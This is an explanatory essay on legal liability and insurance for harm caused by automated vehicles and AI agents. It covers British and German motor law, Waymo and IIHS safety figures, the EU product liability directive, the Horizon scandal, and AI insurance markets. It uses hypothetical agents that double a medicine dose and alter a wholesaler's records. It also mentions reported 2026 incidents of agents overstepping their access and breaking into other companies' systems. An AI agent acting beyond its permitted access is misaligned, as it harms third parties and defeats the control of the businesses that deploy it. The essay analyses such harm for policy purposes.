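Britain has written its rules before driverless cars arrive in large numbers. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car to drive itself if the car can do so safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, such as the manufacturer, must be responsible for how each authorised car drives.

Someone who sits in the driving seat while the system drives is a "user-in-charge", and commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator pursues the company. The user must still take over when the car signals them to, and becomes responsible for the driving again once they have had enough time to respond. They also keep a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. The law firm SHMA explains that a car without a user-in-charge, which may be empty, must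 also have a licensed operator to oversee it.

CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the maker of a faulty sensor. It has to prove that claim under the ordinary rules, but it has engineers and lawyers to help, and the victim doesn't have to wait for the result. If the claim fails, the insurer bears the loss and spreads the cost over its customers.

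Together, the two Acts divide responsibility roughly by the level of automation:

| What the person must do | Who answers for the driving | Who compensates the victim first |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road at all times | The driver | The driver's insurer, if the driver was careless |
| Take over when the car asks | The authorised company, until the time for taking over has run out | The car's insurer, regardless of fault |
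| Nothing, because the car needs no user-in-charge | The authorised company and the licensed operator | The car's insurer, regardless of fault |

Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have been immune under this scheme, because both cars relied on a person to watch the road. The 2024 Act protects people the government has allowed to stop watching, but it does much less about people who should be watching and gradually stop, which led to both deaths.

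The Act also gives the government a remedy for harm too small to sue over. CMS reports that if a company breaks the rules, the government can order it to make amends even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". A company might, for example, have to make amends if its driverless car blocked a street for an hour. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, the government plans to implement the Act in 2027, so no court has yet applied the new immunity.

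Germany reached a similar result for victims mainly by keeping an old rule. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, is strictly liable for any death, injury or damage the car causes, whether a person or a computer is driving. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. A 2017 amendment doubled the maximum compensation when an automated system is driving, to 10 million euros for deaths and injuries. A 2021 law allowed Level 4 cars in approved areas, as long as a "technical supervisor" can switch them off remotely.

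The German rule treats human and automated drivers almost alike, but the British one doesn't. In Britain, a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car won't have to prove carelessness, but one injured by a human driver still will. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians, 70 of them through carelessness, and self-driving cars would injure 80. British insurers would pay for 80 people instead of 70, even though the cars had prevented 20 injuries. This is the same distortion that could discourage a hospital from adopting a more accurate machine. Whether it matters on the roads depends on how much safer the cars are.

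### How safe driverless cars are

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that average drivers would have had.

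Waymo adjusted the human figures for the districts where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. It counted all crashes in which its cars made contact, whoever was at fault, so the figures can't show how often Waymo would be liable. Insurance claims are a closer measure of liability. In a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

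The most useful independent check is an IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

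The IIHS researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. If they had missed as many as they counted, the reduction would still have been 37%. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so they couldn't calculate rates for other companies, and Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe its competitors are. Even Waymo hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three in the same distance, so one or two crashes could change the result.

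At Waymo's level of safety, the distortion in British law almost disappears. If its cars injured 18 pedestrians where human drivers would injure 100, insurers would pay for 18 people instead of 70, even if they paid regardless of who was careless. The distortion could still discourage cars that are only slightly safer than people.

### Comparing a machine with a careful driver

Waymo compares its cars with the average of all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking for a phone. The British standard is higher. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the Act's aim that authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo has modelled a sober, attentive driver to test its software, but it can't calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

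Waymo's injury rate is about 18% of the human average, so a careful driver would have to avoid more than four in five of an average driver's injury crashes to do better. That seems unlikely, because careful drivers can't prevent every crash that other people cause. The gap is much smaller for the less serious crashes in IIHS's San Francisco data, where a driver about a third safer than average would match Waymo.

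A regulator can use these averages to decide whether a fleet should be on the road, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular victim should be compensated, because a court that relied on them would never make the operator of a safe fleet pay. Courts judge human drivers by what a careful driver would have done at that moment, and they could judge a machine the same way. In Tempe, a careful driver would probably have seen Herzberg and braked, so Uber's software would have failed this test, and a court could decide this without examining its code.

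This test has a weakness too. Suppose a child runs into the road one second before impact. A careful person would need most of that second to react, but a computer might begin braking almost at once. If a software fault delays the car's braking until a person would also have braked, a court that compares the car with a human would excuse the fault. Strict liability avoids this problem, and it is affordable on the roads partly because the best cars crash so rarely.

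### What carries over to software agents

These rules depend on conditions that most software agents don't meet. One is a narrow task. Uber's software could run only on roads the company had already mapped, and a British authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances a car may drive itself. A regulator could similarly approve an agent that handles repeat prescriptions for certain medicines up to a maximum dose. Setting such limits would be much harder for a personal assistant that can both book a fitness class and agree to a conference sponsorship.

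Self-driving cars also leave good evidence. The NTSB could follow the Uber software's classifications to a tenth of a second. American companies must report crashes involving automated cars to a federal regulator, and a crash is usually obvious to everyone involved, whereas a patient may never learn about a wrong dose. Even with compulsory reporting, researchers have to decide which crashes to count. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined on public roads were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Researchers who study AI agents would also have to agree on which mistakes to count.

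An AI agent's safety record may also go out of date faster than a self-driving car's. Waymo combines the results from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. That is reasonable if each version improves on the last. But an AI laboratory can replace the model behind an agent with one that behaves quite differently, and 271 million good decisions by the old model wouldn't prove that the new one was safe.

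Compulsory insurance is easier to copy, since a legislature could require businesses to have it before they let an agent dispense medicines. If the British motor rules applied to the pharmacy, the chain's insurer would pay the patient 80,000 euros and then try to recover the money from the software firm or the laboratory. The patient would only have to show that the agent caused the overdose.

The rule on handing over control would also be useful for agents. An agent's request for approval shouldn't make the manager responsible for what happens next unless the manager has enough time and information to respond. A warning at three in the morning that the agent will change a wholesaler's records in ten seconds would give the manager little more chance to act than the alarm in Tempe gave the driver.

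The motor rules would help the wholesaler less. The 2018 Act covers death, injury and damage to property, the main kinds of harm a car can do to a stranger. The wholesaler would probably still bear its loss of 50,000 euros, and the chain could not claim its own 200,000 euros under the policy.

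## Whether an injured person can prove the case

Even under rules like Britain's for self-driving cars, the pharmacy patient would have to prove that the agent caused the overdose. Most other rules also require proof that a particular company was careless or that the agent was defective, and that this led to the double dose.

### What records exist and who holds them

The patient can prove some of this without anyone's help. The prescription lists one strength, the packet lists twice that, and the hospital's notes connect the tablets to the injury. But these documents don't show why the agent doubled the dose.

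The companies hold the rest of the evidence. The chain has its instructions to the agent, including any message from a manager about doubling up before the holiday. Either the chain or the software firm has the log of what the agent read and did. The firm knows what limits it built in, how it tested the agent and whether other customers had complained. Only the laboratory has the model and its internal test results.

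Some of these records may disappear before the patient asks for them. Under the European directive on defective products, an injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for only six months, and that duty may not cover this agent. If a patient takes a year to learn that software chose the dose, the chain may already have lawfully deleted the log.

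Running the agent again may not reveal the error either, and a correct second result doesn't prove that the first was correct. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can lead to different results. If the agent doubles this dose on average once in every 1,000 runs, an expert who repeats the case 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the error. The expert also needs the same files, instructions and version of the model, and the laboratory may have replaced that version.

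Repeated runs can still provide evidence that no court could get from a human pharmacist. Suppose an expert gives the original model the manager's vague message 1,000 times and it doubles the strength in 30 runs, but it does so only once in 1,000 runs with a clearly worded message. About 29 of the 30 errors then come from the vague wording, so the wording very probably caused the patient's overdose. If the clear message had led to 20 errors, only 10 of the 30 would come from the vague wording, and the patient couldn't prove causation this way. The expert can run this test without understanding how the model works, but only if the laboratory provides access to the original model.

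### When each supplier blames another

The chain may claim that the agent didn't follow a clear instruction. The software firm may reply that the model misread a correct file, and the laboratory may reply that the chain's data was a mess. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% chance that the firm's software caused the error, a 35% chance that the model did and a 25% chance that the chain's data did. Although one of them must have caused it, the patient can't show that any one of them probably did, and could lose against all three.

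The patient can avoid this problem by suing the chain for omitting a pharmacist's check, which would probably have caught the double dose in all three situations. Under the directive on defective products, the software firm is liable for defects in both its own software and the model it built in, and there is a 75% chance that one of these caused the error. The English principle of material contribution is less useful here because it applies when several careless companies each contributed to the harm, not when a single unidentified company caused it.

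### Inferring fault from the event

A court can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances of an accident, without examining the AI system. Anat Lior told Axios that a court may reasonably do this if a driverless car runs a red light. English and American courts have long drawn such inferences. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a passer-by. He couldn't show what the workers had done wrong, but the court inferred negligence because barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

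A claimant who wants a court to infer carelessness from the accident itself normally has to show that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident, and that such accidents don't usually happen without carelessness. The defendant can answer with an innocent explanation, such as a faulty traffic light, or with evidence that it took proper care.

Both conditions are hard to meet in the pharmacy case, because three companies had some control over the agent and AI models make mistakes even when everyone has been careful. A doubled dose is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. It is better evidence of a defect than of carelessness, since a product can be defective even if everyone was careful. The inference helps much less when the mistake isn't obvious, as with a tumour missed on an ambiguous scan.

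### Disclosure and presumptions in European law

Articles 9 and 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* give claimants more help. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The prescription and the packet would probably be enough. The court can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, and the company may have to compile new documents from what it has. The company can object that a request goes beyond what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. A defendant can also request evidence from the claimant.

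This power applies only to defendants, and the directive leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law. The patient can't sue the chain under the directive, so the patient can't use Article 9 to get a log that only the chain holds.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 sets out several presumptions. The defendant can rebut each of them. The table's examples of rebuttals apply to the pharmacy case.

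| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How the software firm might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The agent was defective | Use other evidence to show that the agent was safe |
| The agent breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The agent was defective | Show that the agent was as safe as the public could expect despite the breach |
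| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the harm | The agent was defective | Show that the agent correctly copied a doctor's mistake |
| The agent was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | Show that the patient never took the tablets |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Show that the patient could have proved the point normally, or that another explanation is more probable |

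The rule on mandatory safety requirements can cover a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires, but it wouldn't help a patient whose pharmacy had deleted the logs after the legal minimum period for keeping them.

The presumption for excessively difficult cases should matter most for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of difficulty, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. How much the presumption helps depends on the country's ordinary standard of proof. An Irish claimant normally has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, so having to show that a defect is "likely" may not be much easier. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so a patient whose claim is 60% likely to be true could lose under the ordinary rules and win with the presumption.

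The directive's stated aim is to ease the burden of proof without reversing it, but in practice it may come close to a reversal. If nobody can explain why a model produced an output, the software firm will have as much trouble proving that the agent was sound as the patient had proving a defect. No court has applied these rules yet, because they cover only products that reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026.

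### The AI Liability Directive

The wholesaler can't use any of these presumptions, because the directive on defective products compensates only people, not companies. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have helped both people and companies sue for fault.

In such a claim, the wholesaler has to connect a company's carelessness to the agent's decision, and the decision to the loss. The logs may well show that the agent altered the records. With an opaque system, it is much harder to show that the agent did so because someone had been careless. Under the 2022 draft, a court would have presumed this link if the claimant could show three things:

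- the company had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did
- what the system did had caused the damage

For systems that weren't high-risk, the court would also have had to find that the link was excessively difficult to prove. The company could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that the agent altered records just as often with the missing safeguard in place. With a high-risk system, it could also have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and presumed a breach of duty if it refused.

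The draft wouldn't have helped a victim if everyone had been careful. It also left each country to decide whether a loss like the wholesaler's can be compensated, so the wholesaler could have proved the causal link and still lost the case.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft, because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc connects the withdrawal with the Commission's wider effort to simplify European law and make the EU more competitive.

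On 22 October 2026, the parties that support European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament about whether to bring the rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Van Sparrentak accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please President Trump. Kokalari and others on the centre-right replied that Europe needs less regulation and that parts of the AI Act haven't taken effect yet.

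The Commission holds a similar position. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads its work on technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But the disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, among those who see gaps in the law after the recent incidents.

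The AI Act helps some claimants indirectly, since a breach of its safety rules can trigger the presumption of a defect. This is little help to a company like the wholesaler, and most of the duties on high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or later. The centre-right has a reasonable case for seeing how the new product rules work before adding to them. But we won't learn from those rules whether companies can prove claims for fault, because the rules don't cover those claims.

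### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office scandal shows how badly a court can go wrong when it trusts a computer system that the other side can't inspect. From 1999, the Post Office used Horizon, an ordinary accounting system from Fujitsu, to track money in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch and was self-employed, and often prosecuted. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. Many of the shortfalls never existed. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs had created illusory gains and losses, and that some employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

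Until 1999, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the Law Commission was wrong to reason from simple breath-testing devices. Green (2023) points out in *Computer says guilty* that a presumption like this causes miscarriages of justice when nobody can realistically rebut it. To rebut it, the sub-postmasters needed error records that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

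The presumption applies to criminal cases, and Mayer Brown notes that civil courts, where the pharmacy patient would sue, have no equivalent. Lee Castleton still lost in a civil court when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. He had no lawyer at the trial. In 2007 the judge found that Horizon had been working properly and that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

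Sub-postmasters succeeded only when 555 of them sued together and obtained internal records of Horizon's errors. Mr Justice Fraser accepted in his December 2019 judgment that software errors could have caused problems in branch accounts, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). The Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of that, leaving roughly £20,000 for each claimant.

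The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and had still not announced a decision in March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment on computer evidence. Successive governments have resisted changing the presumption because almost every criminal case involves a computer. The government also argues, according to DIGIT, that the injustice came from the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose evidence, which a different presumption wouldn't have prevented. That is partly right, but the presumption made the failure much more damaging because the defendants needed the missing evidence to rebut it. The European directive instead lets courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence about its product.

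Ministers have turned to the rules of criminal procedure instead. In the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, called this a "quick fix" and asked how people can challenge a glitch without proper access to the system. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes*. The drafts would encourage lawyers to follow the existing conditions for using computer evidence. Committee members worried about the consequences of requiring proof in every case that the computer worked. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, left the relevant part of the rules unchanged.

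### Whether AI is really harder

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is confident that ordinary law can deal with the opacity of AI systems. In its draft statement, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, it found the problems of proof "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. Courts regularly decide whether a drug caused an illness that doctors don't fully understand. They also judge human decisions without examining anyone's brain. For example, a patient suing over a human pharmacist's mistake doesn't have to prove whether the pharmacist was tired or distracted.

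Others think the burden is close to impossible for an ordinary claimant. Some of the lawyers in the Singapore group thought a case against an AI system was far harder to prove than other cases. Another difficulty, which Ryan Calo raised with Axios, is that nobody has yet settled what reasonable safety practice looks like. A court knows roughly how a careful pharmacist checks a prescription, but an expert on AI testing may have no agreed standard to apply.

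The Horizon litigation supports both sides. The claimants proved their case once they had the records, which suggests that access matters more than opacity. But Horizon was conventional software, whose errors engineers could trace, and proving the case still took years and cost tens of millions of pounds. If the pharmacy patient needed 60,000 euros' worth of expert work to have an even chance of winning 80,000, the claim would be worth 40,000 on average, which is less than the expert work would cost. It would not be worth bringing unless the patient expected to recover those costs.

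The Taskforce is probably right about the patient's claim against the chain, because the double dose is obvious and the patient can point to the missing check or dose limit without explaining the model. Its view is much less convincing for a claim that the laboratory trained its model carelessly, since the patient would have to identify what the laboratory should have done and show that doing so would have changed this one output.

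Barristers at 4 Pump Court (2026) noted in July that few cases had reached the courts, so there is little case law to settle the argument. The most useful English case would be a negligence claim in which the companies disclosed everything but nobody could explain the output. If the claimant won by relying on tests and error rates, the Taskforce's view would look much stronger. A ruling on whether a laboratory must let the claimant's expert run the old model would be almost as useful.

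In the EU, courts will have to decide whether a single unexplained double dose is an "obvious malfunction", and whether a firm can rebut a presumed defect just by showing that its agent is usually right. If it can, the presumptions will help people injured by unreliable systems, but not the few injured by very reliable ones.

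## Whether liability makes companies more careful, and who can pay

A patient who can prove the case can collect damages only if the defendant has the money to pay. Most positions on liability assume that a company will try harder to prevent accidents if it expects to pay for them. Economists have tested this assumption for decades, often by studying doctors and medical device makers.

### Evidence from medicine

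Between 2003 and 2005, five American states capped the damages that malpractice victims could receive for losses such as pain and suffering. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in those states with hospitals in states without caps, using rates of complications that good care can often prevent. Patient safety gradually declined in the states with caps relative to the others, which suggests that the threat of large awards had made hospitals more careful.

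Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) studies American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty couldn't sue over careless treatment but their families could. Immunity from soldiers' lawsuits seems to have cut spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care prompted by liability may therefore protect the doctor more than the patient. An AI company could react similarly, by adding warnings that users ignore or approval requests that they click through.

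Neither result transfers directly to AI. A laboratory that repairs a model protects everyone who uses it, whereas a careful doctor protects one patient at a time, so the same threat of damages could improve safety more. But a laboratory may not know how to prevent a particular kind of error, however much it spends, while a doctor usually knows what the careful option is.

AI companies have made some changes after being sued. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about a year after Megan Garcia's lawsuit. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after another family sued it over a teenager's suicide. But both companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from regulators, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

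Liability probably matters least where customers can protect themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research in which liability sometimes had little or no effect on product safety, and explains that companies already have a reason to make safe products if customers can judge the risk. A pharmacy chain whose agent doubles doses will look for another supplier regardless of the law. The wholesaler can't switch suppliers, because it never bought the agent. Liability could therefore help the wholesaler more than any other victim, but the wholesaler has the weakest claim under existing law.

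Liability also does little to encourage research that benefits everyone. If a laboratory finds a better way to stop agents overstepping, it bears the whole cost, but its competitors can copy the result. A supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability alone won't solve this problem.

### Evidence on innovation

Evidence is mixed on the common objection that liability discourages useful inventions. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reviews some evidence suggesting that liability can encourage them. In an earlier study by Galasso and Luo, medical-device patents fell significantly in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that prevent injuries. An older study found that large American companies with higher liability insurance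 costs tended to spend more on research.

Their 2019 paper, a draft of their 2022 publication, describes a case where liability did a lot of damage. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the polymer. This worried other suppliers of polymers and silicone, who began to withdraw from the whole implant market.

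Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose safety problems might have distorted the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. U.S. firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. The suppliers' patenting didn't fall, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

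The study's estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year doesn't subtract the benefit of fewer faulty implants. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), which examines lawsuits against leading device makers, has a similar limitation. After a lawsuit, both the companies sued and their rivals introduced fewer new products of the type involved, but there was no such decline in other types of device and no slowdown in patenting. The decline might even be good if the missing products were dangerous.

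Like DuPont, an AI laboratory sells a general-purpose input to many small firms that might go bankrupt. If medical uses accounted for 1% of its income and half of its expected damages, it might forbid them. But a laboratory that runs its model on its own servers can also monitor use and set conditions, whereas a polymer maker can't watch what happens to its product inside a patient. The 36% figure therefore shows what can happen when victims pursue the supplier of a bankrupt firm, but it is a poor forecast for AI. Patents are also a weak measure of progress in software.

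### Companies that can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages a court might award. Suppose a firm worth 1 billion euros runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing 100 billion euros of harm. The expected harm is 100 million euros a year. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only 1 million euros a year.

A safety measure that costs 5 million euros a year and halves the risk would prevent 50 million euros of expected harm but save the firm only 500,000 euros. The firm therefore has no financial reason to adopt it. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because the firm still can't pay more than it has.

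Trout considered which AI developers could have paid $20 billion in damages in mid-2025, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could have. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't have, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have only if their investors provided more money. Both have raised far more since. But a small software firm can be unable to pay even an ordinary claim, and a well-known AI company can go bankrupt, as Character.AI did in 2026.

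### How insurance can enforce care

Insurance makes a firm pay for the risk of a rare disaster every year. If the law required the firm in the example to buy 20 billion euros of cover, a premium that matched the risk would be 20 million euros a year, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The safety measure would then save the firm 10 million in premiums and cost 5 million, so the firm would adopt it. The incentive would still be too weak, because the firm would reject a measure that cost 15 million and prevented the same 50 million of expected harm.

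Liability insurance encourages a company to adopt a safety measure only if the insurer notices the measure and lowers the premium. Otherwise the company pays the same premium however it behaves, and it has less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce it by making the company pay part of each loss, inspecting its operations, or refusing to cover companies that lack basic precautions.

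American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout also cites a study of drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer while monitored. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity as well as a password) standard.

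Others doubt that insurers will have much effect on AI safety, as Schwarcz and Wolff do in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout, who responds to their work, they argue from experience with cyber insurance that insurers struggle to tell careful companies from careless ones, so premiums depend mainly on things like a company's size and sector. They also found that insurers sometimes reduce claims by hiring lawyers who keep damaging information hidden.

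Trout replies that even a crude premium makes a risky business more expensive, which should lead companies to do less of it. That is a good reason to expect companies to release fewer agents, but little reason to expect them to build those agents more carefully. Trout also has an interest in the outcome, as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in this market. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) points out that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that will never owe damages has little to insure.

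### Why AI is hard to insure

An insurer needs past losses to set a price. If it watches 100 pharmacies for a year and sees no claims, it can be 95% confident only that each pharmacy's yearly chance of a claim is below about 3%. If each claim is for 80,000 euros, the yearly premium should be 2,400 euros at a 3% chance but 80 euros at a 0.1% chance. More years of records would narrow the range, but the laboratory may replace the model before the insurer collects them.

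Insurers also need losses that don't all happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% yearly chance of an 80,000-euro claim. It can expect 100 claims a year, costing 8 million euros. If the claims are independent, a year with more than 130 claims will occur less than once in 300 years, so a modest reserve is enough.

Now suppose that every pharmacy uses the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw causes an overdose at all of them. The average cost is still 8 million euros a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes 800 million euros, a hundred times its yearly premium income, in a year when the flaw occurs. It could collect premiums for a decade, appear very profitable, and then become insolvent when the claims arrived.

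Trout finds that insurers price disasters fairly well once they have thought of them, even with little data. They did badly with the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the business closures of the Covid pandemic because they had not considered these at all. The incidents of 2026 alerted insurers to the risk of agents breaking into other companies' systems.

### The insurance market in 2026

Most insurance policies don't mention AI. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Douglas) cites a report that puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks in this "silent" cover. Courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favour, but the customer may have to sue first. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market is split and has no clear standard. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said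 their clients had already suffered AI-related losses.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). By July, insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use the exclusions. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies.

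Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition as covering any system trained on data that can "create content or responses". This is broad enough that it would probably include the pharmacy's agent, so a chain whose policy contained this exclusion might have to pay the patient's 80,000 euros itself. Other policies may still cover some losses. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) suggests, for example, that cyber or property insurance may cover a business interruption that AI causes.

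Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies without excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually cover a security event, such as a hacker getting in. An agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it, and some insurers may decide that a costly autonomous decision isn't a cyber event. Some are also discussing exclusions for the kind of loss they can least afford, in which the failure of one model harms many companies at once.

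Customers can also buy policies written for AI. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover problems such as a model that performs worse than expected or produces false information. Other start-ups in the market include AIUC, Testudo and Vouch. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor its clients' agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that can block a bad decision, such as a doubled dose of medicine, is much more likely to prevent harm than one that sends out a questionnaire once a year. But if many clients rely on the same monitoring system, a flaw in it could cause many losses at once.

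### Compulsory insurance

Companies with too few assets to pay the damages they might owe have little reason to buy insurance, so a government may have to require it, as most do for cars. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to have financial cover, which made it harder for them to avoid their liabilities through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially. They also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. A similar rule for AI would probably make some small software firms leave the market.

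Trout would require insurance only from the few developers of the most powerful models, and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and it would have to come from an outside insurer because the developer's own insurance subsidiary would do little to restrain it. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. For $300 million, that would be $18–30 million a year, a fair price if the insurer expected to pay the full amount once every 10 to 17 years. Insurers would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million. The developers would then have to set up a jointly owned insurer, or the government would have to make insurance companies share the risk.

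This plan wouldn't help the pharmacy's victims, since an overdose isn't a catastrophe. Trout thinks a broad requirement covering small accidents would do little for safety, because insurers make less effort with small policies. Such a requirement could still get victims paid, which is the main reason for compulsory motor insurance.

Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that liability insurance often duplicates cover that victims already have. A patient may pay for health insurance and, through higher medicine prices, for the pharmacy's liability insurance against the same hospital bill. Strict liability would add to this duplication, and Geistfeld thinks the extra cost could exceed the benefit of fewer accidents. The objection is weaker where the health insurer can recover the bill from the liable company and so charge lower premiums. It doesn't apply to losses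 that the patient's own insurance excludes.

### Caps and shared pools

The United States adopted a different arrangement for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators of large reactors must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which makes roughly $16 billion available. The law caps liability at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond it.

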